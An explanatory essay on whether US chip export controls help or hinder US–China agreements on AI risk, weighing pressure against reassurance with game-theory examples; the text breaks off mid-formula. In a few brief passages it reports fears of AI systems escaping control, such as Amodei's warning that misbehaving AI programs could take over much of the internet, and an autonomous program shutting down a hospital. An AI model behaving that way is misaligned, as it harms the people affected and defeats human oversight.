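# Pressure or reassurance: how the United States might bring China to agreements on AI risk

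## What are the two governments trying to agree on, and what is the dispute about pressure?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 their governments have discussed, on and off, how to limit the dangers. During that time, Washington has also restricted which computer chips Chinese companies can buy. American officials and analysts disagree about whether those restrictions make Beijing more willing or less willing to accept agreements on AI risk.

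The two policies overlapped in the week of 15 to 20 November 2026. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and on 17 November China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Two days later President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen and, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Trump then told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

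The events of that week fit both sides of the American argument. Supporters of pressure can point out that Beijing protested but still reached an agreement. Sceptics can answer that Beijing gave only words, and that the two governments had planned a November exchange on AI before the new chip rule came out.

### The two theories

One theory is that Beijing makes concessions when refusing would hurt its interests. Its supporters want Washington to negotiate from strength, seeking an agreement while keeping or widening its advantage. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not bargain in good faith on AI safety unless Washington combines narrow talks with maximum pressure through those controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related claim in May 2026, saying that the American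 lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If this theory is right, Beijing should respond to rising pressure by protesting at first and then making better offers. It should make worse offers if Washington loosens the controls, because it would use the chips it gained to shrink the capability gap (the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones) and see less reason to accept limits as it drew level.

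The opposing theory starts from how Beijing sees the same measures. If Washington promises to keep China behind and then proposes safety rules, Beijing may conclude that the rules serve the same purpose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wrote that a strategy which publicly ties Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder, according to the news site Domino Theory. In the same article, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further, calling the controls an act of aggression that he would consider loosening in return for a safety pact. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, treats the talks themselves as a way out of the contest for supremacy. This camp recommends varying degrees of reassurance, meaning acts intended to convince a rival that one does not plan to exploit or subordinate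 it. It expects rising pressure to make Beijing stall, turn every safety meeting into a meeting about chips, and spend more on chips of its own. If pressure falls, the camp expects Beijing to become more willing to discuss risks on their merits and accept obligations it had seen as traps.

Some facts fit both theories equally well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that when the two governments met on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the chip controls lifted. McGuire's camp sees this as an attempt to get chips, while Triolo's sees a government too aggrieved by the controls to focus on anything else. Carnegie rejects any "chips for safety" deal, so one can be sceptical of concessions on chips without favouring maximum pressure.

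"Pressure" can also mean either the American lead or the controls. Bessent credits the lead, while McGuire wants tighter controls, partly to enlarge it. But the US could lead because it has better researchers or more capital, and Domino Theory points out that Bessent did not specify how much the controls contribute. Beijing might well negotiate because it worries about falling behind, and still take a new chip ban as an insult. So evidence that the lead has helped does not yet show that the controls have.

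### What the export controls cover

Under US export controls, a company that wants to send certain goods, software or know-how to China must first apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license, which BIS can refuse. The rules also apply to many foreign companies whose products rely on American technology.

The best-known controls apply to the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. BIS sets performance limits, and sellers need a licence for any chip that exceeds them. On 20 November, Bessent said the H200, the second-best processor from the American designer Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A second set of rules covers chipmaking equipment, the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon.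 Without these rules, China could respond to a chip ban by buying the equipment and making the chips itself.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company even fairly ordinary American technology that an unlisted company in the same country could buy without one, and BIS often refuses to grant it. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has been on the list since 2019.

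Remote access was long the gap in this system. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains the term as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting it. A Chinese developer could rent the use of chips in a third country that it was not allowed to import, and BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. The November rule requires a licence once a data centre anywhere in the world provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

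Computing power gets this attention because AI developers need a great deal of it and governments can restrict it. Training a large model means running an enormous amount of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of numerical settings, which keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Developers also need chips to serve customers and to run experiments for the next model. Ideas and researchers cross borders fairly easily, but advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so a government can count them and hold them back. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's policy paper on the years to 2028 likewise calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. Anthropic competes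 with Chinese developers and gains if they stay behind, so its word should not settle the matter, though the technical point is widely shared.

The controls' practical effect is more doubtful. Mallaby objects that they did not stop China from creating powerful AI. Trump conceded on 20 November that China would make its own chips if America sold it none, while Bessent said the same day that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Controls that barely slow Chinese developers would give Washington little to bargain with and would still cause offence.

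### A ladder of possible agreements

An "agreement on AI risk" could be anything from a scheduled meeting to foreign inspectors in a data centre. The possibilities are easier to compare when ranked roughly by how much Beijing would have to concede, from least to most.

1. Talks. Beijing spends its officials' time and gets an occasion to complain about chips. The two governments have reached this rung several times. They held a session on AI inside their trade negotiations in September 2026, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, and later that month the presidents agreed on a standing dialogue with a further round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Washington calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

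2. An incident channel. This is a line on which one government can warn the other about a serious AI accident or attack, such as an autonomous program that shuts down a hospital across the border. The presidents agreed to create one in September, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. A working channel takes more than a telephone. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for passing the news on. Beijing would also have to admit now and then that a Chinese system had gone wrong.

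3. A statement on human control. Joe Biden and Xi said in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent now claims something broader, that Trump and Xi agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is weaker: it has Xi urging both sides to keep AI under human control, and it reports no joint pledge on military operations. Without inspection such a statement may well be cheaper than a working incident channel. It stands higher here because it touches on how the armed forces fight.

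4. Shared testing practices. Developers test a model before release to find out, for instance, whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Governments that compare their methods reveal something about what their models can do and how well they understand them. Bessent expected an exchange on testing at the November meeting, as The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump's "joint guardrails" might include one, but he announced no common procedure.

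5. Verified limits on development. Both countries would cap or slow some kinds of AI work and let the other check. McGuire's long-term goal is close to this: Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as wanting agreements that constrain China's development of AI, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The Center for American Progress (2026) urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it expected no treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the AFP preview of the November talks that The Straits Times carried, called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The governments are nowhere near this rung.

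So Beijing has accepted the cheap items, and the evidence about pressure comes almost entirely from them. How far does it carry upward? Probably not very far, and a little algebra shows why. Let V be what an agreement is worth to Beijing in reduced danger, and R the costs that Beijing escapes by not refusing. Let C be the cost of keeping the terms, and X the loss that Beijing expects if Washington exploits the deal. Beijing should accept when

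V + R > C + X.

Supporters of pressure say that it raises R. Critics say that it also raises X, and by more. For talks, C and X are close to zero, so Beijing will probably attend whatever Washington does about chips, and its attendance cannot show which side is right. With verified limits, however, inspectors might learn things that help American developers or military planners, and a freeze could leave China permanently behind. X may then be the largest of the four terms, so a chip rule that did not disrupt talks could still prevent an agreement on limits.

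McGuire said at a panel discussion, reported by VOA, that September's limited results might already be near the most the relationship allows, because China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. On his theory, a much larger American lead could make more ambitious agreements possible. Nobody has tested this, so the limited results so far do not refute him.

### What each theory assumes about the other side

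Much of the dispute is about whether China seeks security or dominance. A state that seeks security would keep to mutual restraint if it could be sure that the other side did too, while one that seeks dominance would use the other side's restraint to pull ahead. Reassurance would therefore give China chips and time if it seeks dominance, but pressure may frighten off a government that would have cooperated if it seeks security. Friendly statements from China are weak evidence of which it seeks, because a state seeking dominance also has good reason to make them.

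Beijing faces the same puzzle about Washington, and American officials have not made the benign answer easy to believe. Bessent said in May that the US would build American best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that whoever wins super intelligence wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan concludes that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That fairly describes negotiating from strength, but an American government that merely feared a Chinese lead might talk the same way, so Beijing also has difficulty telling the two apart.

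Reassurance about intentions also differs from coercive assurance, a narrower promise that coercion itself requires. Coercion means imposing or threatening penalties that will end if the target does what the coercer asks. Coercive assurance is the promise that they will end, and the target has to believe it. If Washington offered to relax the remote-access rule once Beijing accepted common testing practices, that would be coercive assurance, and it could work even if Beijing still believed American aims were hostile. A general effort to persuade Beijing that Washington did not want to hold China down would be reassurance, whether or not it changed that rule.

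The difference matters for the chip controls because R in the inequality includes only the losses that Beijing can avoid by agreeing. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and its announcement set no condition on AI safety that Beijing could meet to have the rule withdrawn. Controls that will stay in place whatever Beijing signs do not add to R. If they bring Beijing closer to an agreement, they must do so in another way, such as by convincing Chinese leaders that China cannot win the race.

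## How is pressure supposed to bring Beijing to an agreement?

Supporters of pressure tend to rely on one of two mechanisms, often without distinguishing between them. Under conditional coercion, Washington imposes a penalty on China, says what it wants, and lifts the penalty once Beijing complies. Under the structural version, Washington builds a lead so large and lasting that Beijing comes to want limits on both countries, since they would hold back the stronger one too. This version includes no offer to lift the pressure.

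These mechanisms require opposite policies on chips. A president who uses the controls to bargain has to be willing to sell the chips in the end, while one who relies on the lead has to keep refusing, because sales would shrink it. He could perhaps trade away the less important controls and keep the rest.

### Costs that stop when Beijing complies

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why coercion fails without coercive assurance. If a guard threatens to shoot a man who takes one more step, the man has a reason to stop only if he believes the guard won't shoot him if he does.

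A simple condition captures this. Let h be the harm that American measures do to China, and c the cost to Beijing of complying. Let q be the probability that Beijing suffers the harm if it refuses, and q′ the probability that it suffers the harm even if it complies. Refusing costs Beijing qh on average, while complying costs q′h + c. Beijing therefore complies when

(q − q′)h ≥ c.

The left side is the full expression for R, the losses that Beijing avoids by not refusing. The c on the right is the burden of keeping the terms plus the expected loss from American exploitation, minus the value to Beijing of the reduced danger under the agreement.

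Suppose h is 10, c is 4 and q is 0.9, so Beijing is fairly sure that refusing will hurt. If it also thinks the controls will probably stay after it signs, with q′ at 0.8, then signing reduces its expected harm by only 0.1 × 10 = 1, well short of 4, and it refuses. Doubling h to 20 raises the reduction to only 2, so Washington would have to quadruple the harm before Beijing gave in. But if Beijing believes that Washington would very likely lift the controls, with q′ at 0.2, signing reduces its expected harm by 7, and it accepts at the original level of harm.

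But Washington cannot simply add a promise at the end. The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) that whatever makes a threat believable often makes the accompanying promise less believable, which he calls the assurance dilemma. If Congress wrote the chip limits into law, q would rise to 1, since no president could quietly let them lapse. But a president would also find it harder to lift them in return for a Chinese concession. If q′ rose from 0.2 to 0.7 as a result, signing would save Beijing only 3, and it would refuse a deal that it would have taken under the weaker threat.

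For the chip controls, q′ is probably high. The November rule had no AI condition, and American reasons for the controls go well beyond AI safety. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), justifies them by pointing to censorship, surveillance in Xinjiang, hacking and the Chinese military's plans for AI. All of those reasons would remain if China signed an agreement on testing models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), says the obvious question for Beijing is what safety cooperation would even look like while Washington restricts China's computing power.

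Beijing can also hope that some of the pressure will go away without any concession on AI. The Trump administration approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, four months before an AI dialogue was announced, according to Domino Theory. If Chinese officials expect more such decisions, q falls. This weakens coercion as much as an equal rise in q′ would, because only the difference between the two matters.

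Few people in the AI debate have proposed conditional coercion outright. The clearest case is *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which argues that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries. Mallaby's idea of loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact has a similar structure, though it is framed as an offer rather than a threat. Both require Beijing to believe that Washington would ease the pressure after getting what it asked for.

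### McGuire's case for a wider lead

McGuire rejects that trade and wants any AI dialogue to exclude export controls. That would make q and q′ equal, so conditional coercion would have no effect. His argument depends instead on the US lead itself.

If a terrorist group used an AI model to build a biological weapon, both the United States and China could suffer catastrophically, and he accepts that only cooperation can deal with this risk in the long run. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and therefore treat safety talks as a way to get technology. He cites the 2024 Geneva meeting as proof.

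McGuire adds that China distrusts arms control and would regard any limit on its AI as arms control. He writes that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington helped bring about the Soviet decline. China has also not been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. By McGuire's account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before that crisis, but within a year of it they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

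McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind in AI, a significant gap, but one Beijing believes it can close. An agreement with serious limits would stop China from catching up, so he expects Beijing to reject such an agreement, or to sign it and cheat.

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its chip export controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Or it could stop Chinese developers from buying, renting and smuggling American chips, and so widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, which is the option he favours. With a lead that large, he argues, Beijing would see American AI as a profound threat to its security and would accept constraints on itself in return for even modest constraints on American AI. He wants Trump to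 create the conditions for such an agreement but not to seek one yet.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, believes pressure is already working. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he describes meetings in China with Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists. They complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and the Entity List, in that order, then asked to move the conversation from competition to managed risk. This first-hand testimony is useful, but McGuire says Beijing has long sought an AI safety dialogue, so a request for one does not show that pressure changed anything. Beall also blames the failure in Geneva on a lack of American leverage, although Washington had already restricted chip sales to China for more than a year.

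McGuire's nuclear history also poses a problem for his theory. The United States had a large lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons throughout the 1950s, when he says negotiations produced nothing. The change in 1962 was that the Cuban missile crisis badly frightened both governments. He might answer that Moscow fully felt the American lead only during the crisis. Even so, the example supports waiting for a shock, the option he rejects, at least as well as the one he recommends.

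### How far behind is China?

Most estimates from the first half of 2026 put the capability gap at less than a year. In January the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. McGuire's figure of eight months dates from May. On 14 May Anthropic said only that American systems were at least several months ahead, and called such estimates uncertain. By September KPBS was reporting that Chinese models were just as capable by some measures. Eight months looks like a fair figure for the spring, though these sources did not all measure the same thing and the gap may have changed since.

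A lead in months is also a poor measure of what one country can do to the other. Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and government offices. An American company could release the best model in September and fall behind a Chinese one in October. To want a treaty, Beijing would have to fear a particular American capability, such as a system that Chinese defenders could not keep out of their military networks.

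McGuire clearly expects a longer lead to produce fear of this kind. He writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. If that continues, an eight-month lead means a fourfold difference in capability, an 18-month lead about 23-fold, and a 24-month lead 64-fold. These figures are only arithmetic on his claim, but they show why he calls two years an eternity in this field. Nobody knows what ratio, if any, would frighten Chinese leaders into accepting limits.

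Anthropic argues that Washington might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened controls enough to stop Chinese developers from making up for their country's small output of AI chips. McGuire says China will manufacture only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China is still only eight months behind, and Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad, and practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up the same abilities cheaply.

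The other explanation is that chips matter less than supporters of the controls believe. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points to researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who got strong performance from a limited number of chips. It concludes that the controls have slowed China's progress but will only postpone the arrival of very powerful Chinese AI. Anthropic replies that clever methods multiply computing power rather than replace it, and that developers need chips to run the experiments that produce those methods. Both explanations probably contain some truth. The November rule on rented computing should help show which matters more, since it targets one of the routes that Anthropic blames. If Washington enforces the rule well and the gap is still about eight months at the end of 2027, McGuire's 18 months will look unattainable through chip controls.

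### What Bessent, Anthropic and Amodei add

Bessent claimed that the American lead made Beijing want to talk, which is a less developed version of the argument. The claim is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect a two-year lead to achieve more than an eight-month one. Bessent also wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Beijing might share that aim regardless of the size of the American lead.

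Anthropic has two arguments for a wide lead, one about Beijing's willingness to make agreements and the other about safety at home. The safety argument is that if Chinese models are nearly level with American ones, companies in both countries will hurry to release new products, and their governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would give American developers time to be careful. This argument is respectable, and it would hold even if no lead ever persuaded Beijing to sign anything.

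Anthropic says productive engagement with Beijing on safety is most likely when the United States has a large capability advantage. In the company's favourable scenario for 2028, that lead gives Washington significant leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. The paper gives no example of a technological lead that won this kind of cooperation. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as dogma and ignoring evidence against them. That criticism is harsh on the paper's discussion of chips, which cites a fair amount of evidence, but it is largely right about the claim that a lead would bring cooperation.

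Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another use for the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposes that each company give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them.

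Amodei treats the American lead as time that Washington can use for safety work, while McGuire wants to preserve it. If American developers are eight months ahead and spend an extra eight months on safety while Chinese developers carry on, they lose the advantage that was supposed to bring Beijing to negotiate. The two plans are compatible only if the lead grows faster than American companies use it up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to widen the lead, over three to five years, to make room for negotiating limits later. Beijing's Foreign Ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering.

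Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI programs could take over much of the internet. A lead that matures in three to five years would come too late to help negotiate against that danger. He partly allows for this by saying that governments need not take his steps strictly in order. The Indian Express reports that he would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. More ambitious measures might follow, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

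Even the narrow agreements would require something of China. Anthropic's May paper says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, so a testing rule would mean new work for most of them. But such a rule would be far less of a burden than a cap on development, and Beijing might accept it for its own protection without any change in the US lead. If it did, supporters of the structural theory could not cite the agreement as evidence that widening the lead works.

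Anthropic's commercial interests go beyond its rivalry with Chinese developers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, advertised a potential market of $30 trillion, and was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. But Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide, which presumably cost it revenue. The company's commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence for its claims about Beijing, and it has not supplied any. McGuire has no comparable product to sell, but he helped run the policy he now wants to extend.

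### When would both countries sign?

Even if McGuire is right that a wider American lead makes Beijing more willing to accept limits, an agreement also needs Washington's consent. The same lead should make Washington less willing, because the country that is ahead gives up more by stopping.

An invented example shows how these effects interact. Let g be the size of the American lead, in arbitrary units. Suppose that continuing to race is worth 6 − g to China and 2 + g to the United States, and that equal limits are worth 4 to each. China signs if 4 is at least 6 − g, so g must be 2 or more. The United States signs if 4 is at least 2 + g, so g must be 2 or less. Both would sign only if g is exactly 2, and then neither would gain anything. Racing and limits are each worth 8 in total, so any gain to one country from an agreement is a loss to the other.

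Suppose that racing endangers both countries, for example because a developer might lose control of an advanced system, and that this danger reduces the value of racing by 1 for each. Racing is then worth 5 − g to China and 1 + g to the United States, and both would sign equal limits at any lead from 1 to 3.

| American lead (g) | Racing is worth to China | Racing is worth to the US | Who would sign equal limits, worth 4 to each? |
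|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Only the US |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Both, though China gains nothing |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Both |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Both, though the US gains nothing |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | Only China |

With an American lead of 5, China gets nothing from racing and would welcome equal limits, as McGuire hopes. But Washington will refuse them, because racing is worth 6 to the United States and equal limits only 4. An agreement is still possible, because it preserves 2 units of value that the danger would otherwise destroy, but only on unequal terms. Limits worth 7 to the United States and 1 to China would leave each of them 1 better off than racing. In practice, these might cap Chinese training runs well below American ones.

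This seems to be the deal McGuire has in mind. He says China would have little leverage in the negotiations and speaks of modest constraints on American capabilities. So a large lead might well bring an agreement, but one that mostly restrains China. That would suit an American official worried mainly about Chinese AI, but would offer much less to someone equally worried about an accident in an American laboratory.

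The example also suggests that a bigger lead and a greater sense of danger affect the prospects for agreement differently. If the danger reduces the value of racing by d for each country, both will sign equal limits when g is between 2 − d and 2 + d. Pressure raises g, which helps if the lead is below this range and hurts if it is already near the top. Greater danger widens the range in both directions. The upper end depends on how much Washington fears the race, and the lower end on how much Beijing does. If American leaders saw no danger, the upper end would fall to 2, however frightened Beijing was.

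In September, when Amodei and others called for a slowdown, Trump said that demands for his administration to step in were part of a conspiracy that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS. He has since promised joint guardrails, so a single outburst is limited evidence. Still, it suggests that, at the current gap between the two countries, Washington may already be more reluctant than Beijing to accept limits on development.

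The history of nuclear arms control gives this picture some support. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, when Moscow had roughly caught up in numbers. Both had reason to fear a further buildup, and neither had to sign as an inferior. But they signed the 1963 test ban while Washington was far ahead, so not every kind of agreement requires near-equality. The invented numbers don't show where eight months falls in the range, and a critic could place it near the top as easily as a supporter could place it below the bottom.

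### The fear of permanent second place

At a lead of 5, China should accept the unequal deal because 1 is better than nothing. But Beijing might still refuse if it expected the terms to get worse later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two governments can both prefer a settlement to a fight and still fail to reach one, because one of them will be stronger in the future and cannot commit now to keeping the terms then.

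Extending the example to two rounds shows how this can leave China worse off for signing than for refusing. If China refuses and keeps racing, it gets 0 in the first round and narrows the American lead from 5 to 4, so racing is worth 1 to it in the second, for a total of 1. If it signs and Washington keeps to the deal, China gets 1 in each round, a total of 2. But suppose the agreement limits training while American companies keep building data centres and the chip controls stay in place. Washington could then break out in the second round with a lead of 7. It would be tempted to do so, because racing would be worth 8 to it and keeping its word only 7. If it did, China would get 1 and then −2, a total of −1.

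If p is the probability that Washington keeps the deal, signing is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, to China. That is better than racing only if p is more than two-thirds. If the Chinese government thought p was one-half, it would reject the deal, even though signing would leave it better off if Washington kept its side.

There are signs that people in Beijing think this way. When Beall told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied that it had not ended well for the Soviet Union. Goldstein and Salib build their proposal around the same fear. That fear applies even to a measure that looks fair, such as Amodei's speed limit. If both countries may improve their AI only at an agreed rate, whichever is ahead when the limit begins stays ahead for as long as it lasts.

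McGuire concedes that an agreement with China today would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it. But if the United States had a much larger lead, he says, Beijing would fear that Washington would use its superior models to detect any violation and would then retaliate. He does not explain how the models would detect violations, but presumably American agencies would use them to find hidden training runs, whether by breaking into Chinese networks or by sifting intelligence faster than analysts can.

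This might deter some cheating, though the technology would have to work very well. Gordon Chang, an American critic of China, told Fox News after the presidents' 2023 summit in San Francisco that any AI deal would be unenforceable, because monitoring it would require inspecting military software, which neither country would allow. Better spying might still detect violations without inspectors, but less reliably than inspections would, and an American president would have to decide whether to retaliate based on evidence he might not be able to publish.

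Even with perfect detection, McGuire's answer would explain only why China would keep its promises. Fearon's objection is about whether the United States would keep its own, and a large American lead makes that problem worse. With weaker models, China would find it harder to tell whether American developers were breaking the limits, and would have less to retaliate with if they were. If the United States could punish China for cheating, it could also punish China without cause, which raises q′ again. McGuire's plan therefore needs either a way for Beijing to check American conduct or something Washington would lose by breaking the agreement. He proposes neither, and by keeping export controls out of the talks, he rules out the most obvious thing Washington could offer.

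## How could pressure make an agreement less likely?

A government that acts only to protect itself can still make its rival less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this the security dilemma. The case against pressure relies heavily on this idea, because Beijing has to respond to what American measures could do to China, whatever Washington intended.

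### The security dilemma

Countries rarely have a defence as harmless as bars on a window, which alarm only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was right that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but overlooked that Britain could use its navy to threaten German trade and colonies in every quarrel.

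An American lead in AI could similarly serve both defense and attack. A model that finds weak points in American networks so that engineers can repair them will also find weak points in Chinese networks. Even if Beijing trusted the current president not to exploit them, it would have to consider the next president, since leaders cannot bind their successors.

MacCarthy describes how, by July 2026, the two governments were also restricting each other's AI models. American authorities used export controls to decide who could use the most capable American models, partly because they suspected that someone in China might use them to attack American infrastructure. Chinese leaders had the same fear about the United States. They were moving to keep China's best models closed, and told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance. The American government was also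 moving towards a ban on Chinese models in American agencies and companies. Fear is probably not the only motive, as MacCarthy also suspects a wish to protect American companies from competition.

The dilemma is worse when leaders don't realise they are in one. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt targeted should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. An American official who sees the chip controls as plainly defensive can make the same mistake and take every Chinese complaint about them as proof of ambition. The official might be right about China, but a government that was merely frightened would make much the same complaint.

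### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis (1976) argued that when each state's search for security makes others insecure, all of them tend to assume the worst, and their insecurity leads to more insecurity. MIT OpenCourseWare's course memo *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* describes the steps in this spiral model. One state punishes another, expecting better behaviour, but the target becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way.

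In the deterrence model, a state makes a mistake by conceding. It gives something up in the hope of calming its rival, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally refuses, the rival no longer believes the state's warnings and goes too far.

These models imply opposite policies, and Jervis did not think either was right in general. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Domsalla's study notes on the 1976 book, quotes him as writing that the effect of threats depends largely on what the other side intends. Threats may well restrain a state that wants to expand, but they frighten one that wants only to be left alone, and policymakers don't know which kind of rival they face.

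British leaders in the 1930s believed that the First World War had come partly from mutual fear, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy would have suited a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it instead helped destroy Europe. He also suggests that France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s by demanding so much security against Germany that it increased the hostility it feared.

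The MIT OpenCourseWare memo adds that the effect of a concession also depends on whether an aggressor knows that it is the aggressor. A state that knows this will assume that its rival does too, and will read any concession as weakness. But some aggressors sincerely believe that they are the injured party. The memo puts Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II in this group, and suggests that conceding to such a state may be safer than standing firm.

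A concession is also riskier if it makes the rival stronger, since a stronger rival can enlarge its aims. Selling chips would strengthen China, because Chinese developers can use them to train better models whatever Beijing promised in return. A public statement that Washington does not seek to overthrow the Communist Party would add nothing to China's computing power. So the deterrence model is a better argument against selling chips than against reassurance in general. The memo also allows that threats and concessions may both work with some rivals and both fail with others, so evidence that pressure has failed with Beijing would not show that concessions would succeed.

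### How much trust does an agreement need?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd expressed this reasoning mathematically. In a hypothetical case, Beijing is a security-seeker deciding whether to restrain its AI development. It does not know whether Washington is a security-seeker too, or a dominance-seeker that will race ahead while China holds back. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Beijing, using invented numbers.

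| | Washington restrains itself | Washington races |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing restrains itself | R = 3 | S = −3 |
| Beijing races | T = 2 | P = 1 |

In the usual game theory notation, R is the reward for mutual restraint, T is the temptation to race while the other side holds back, P is the punishment when both race, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone. Beijing counts as a security-seeker because its R is greater than its T, so it would rather keep a bargain than cheat on it. For a dominance-seeker, T is greater than R.

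Let p be the probability, in Beijing's judgement, that Washington is a security-seeker. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, note that Kydd defines trust as this kind of belief. If a security-seeking Washington would restrain itself and a dominance-seeking one would race, restraint is worth pR + (1 − p)S to Beijing on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

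p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

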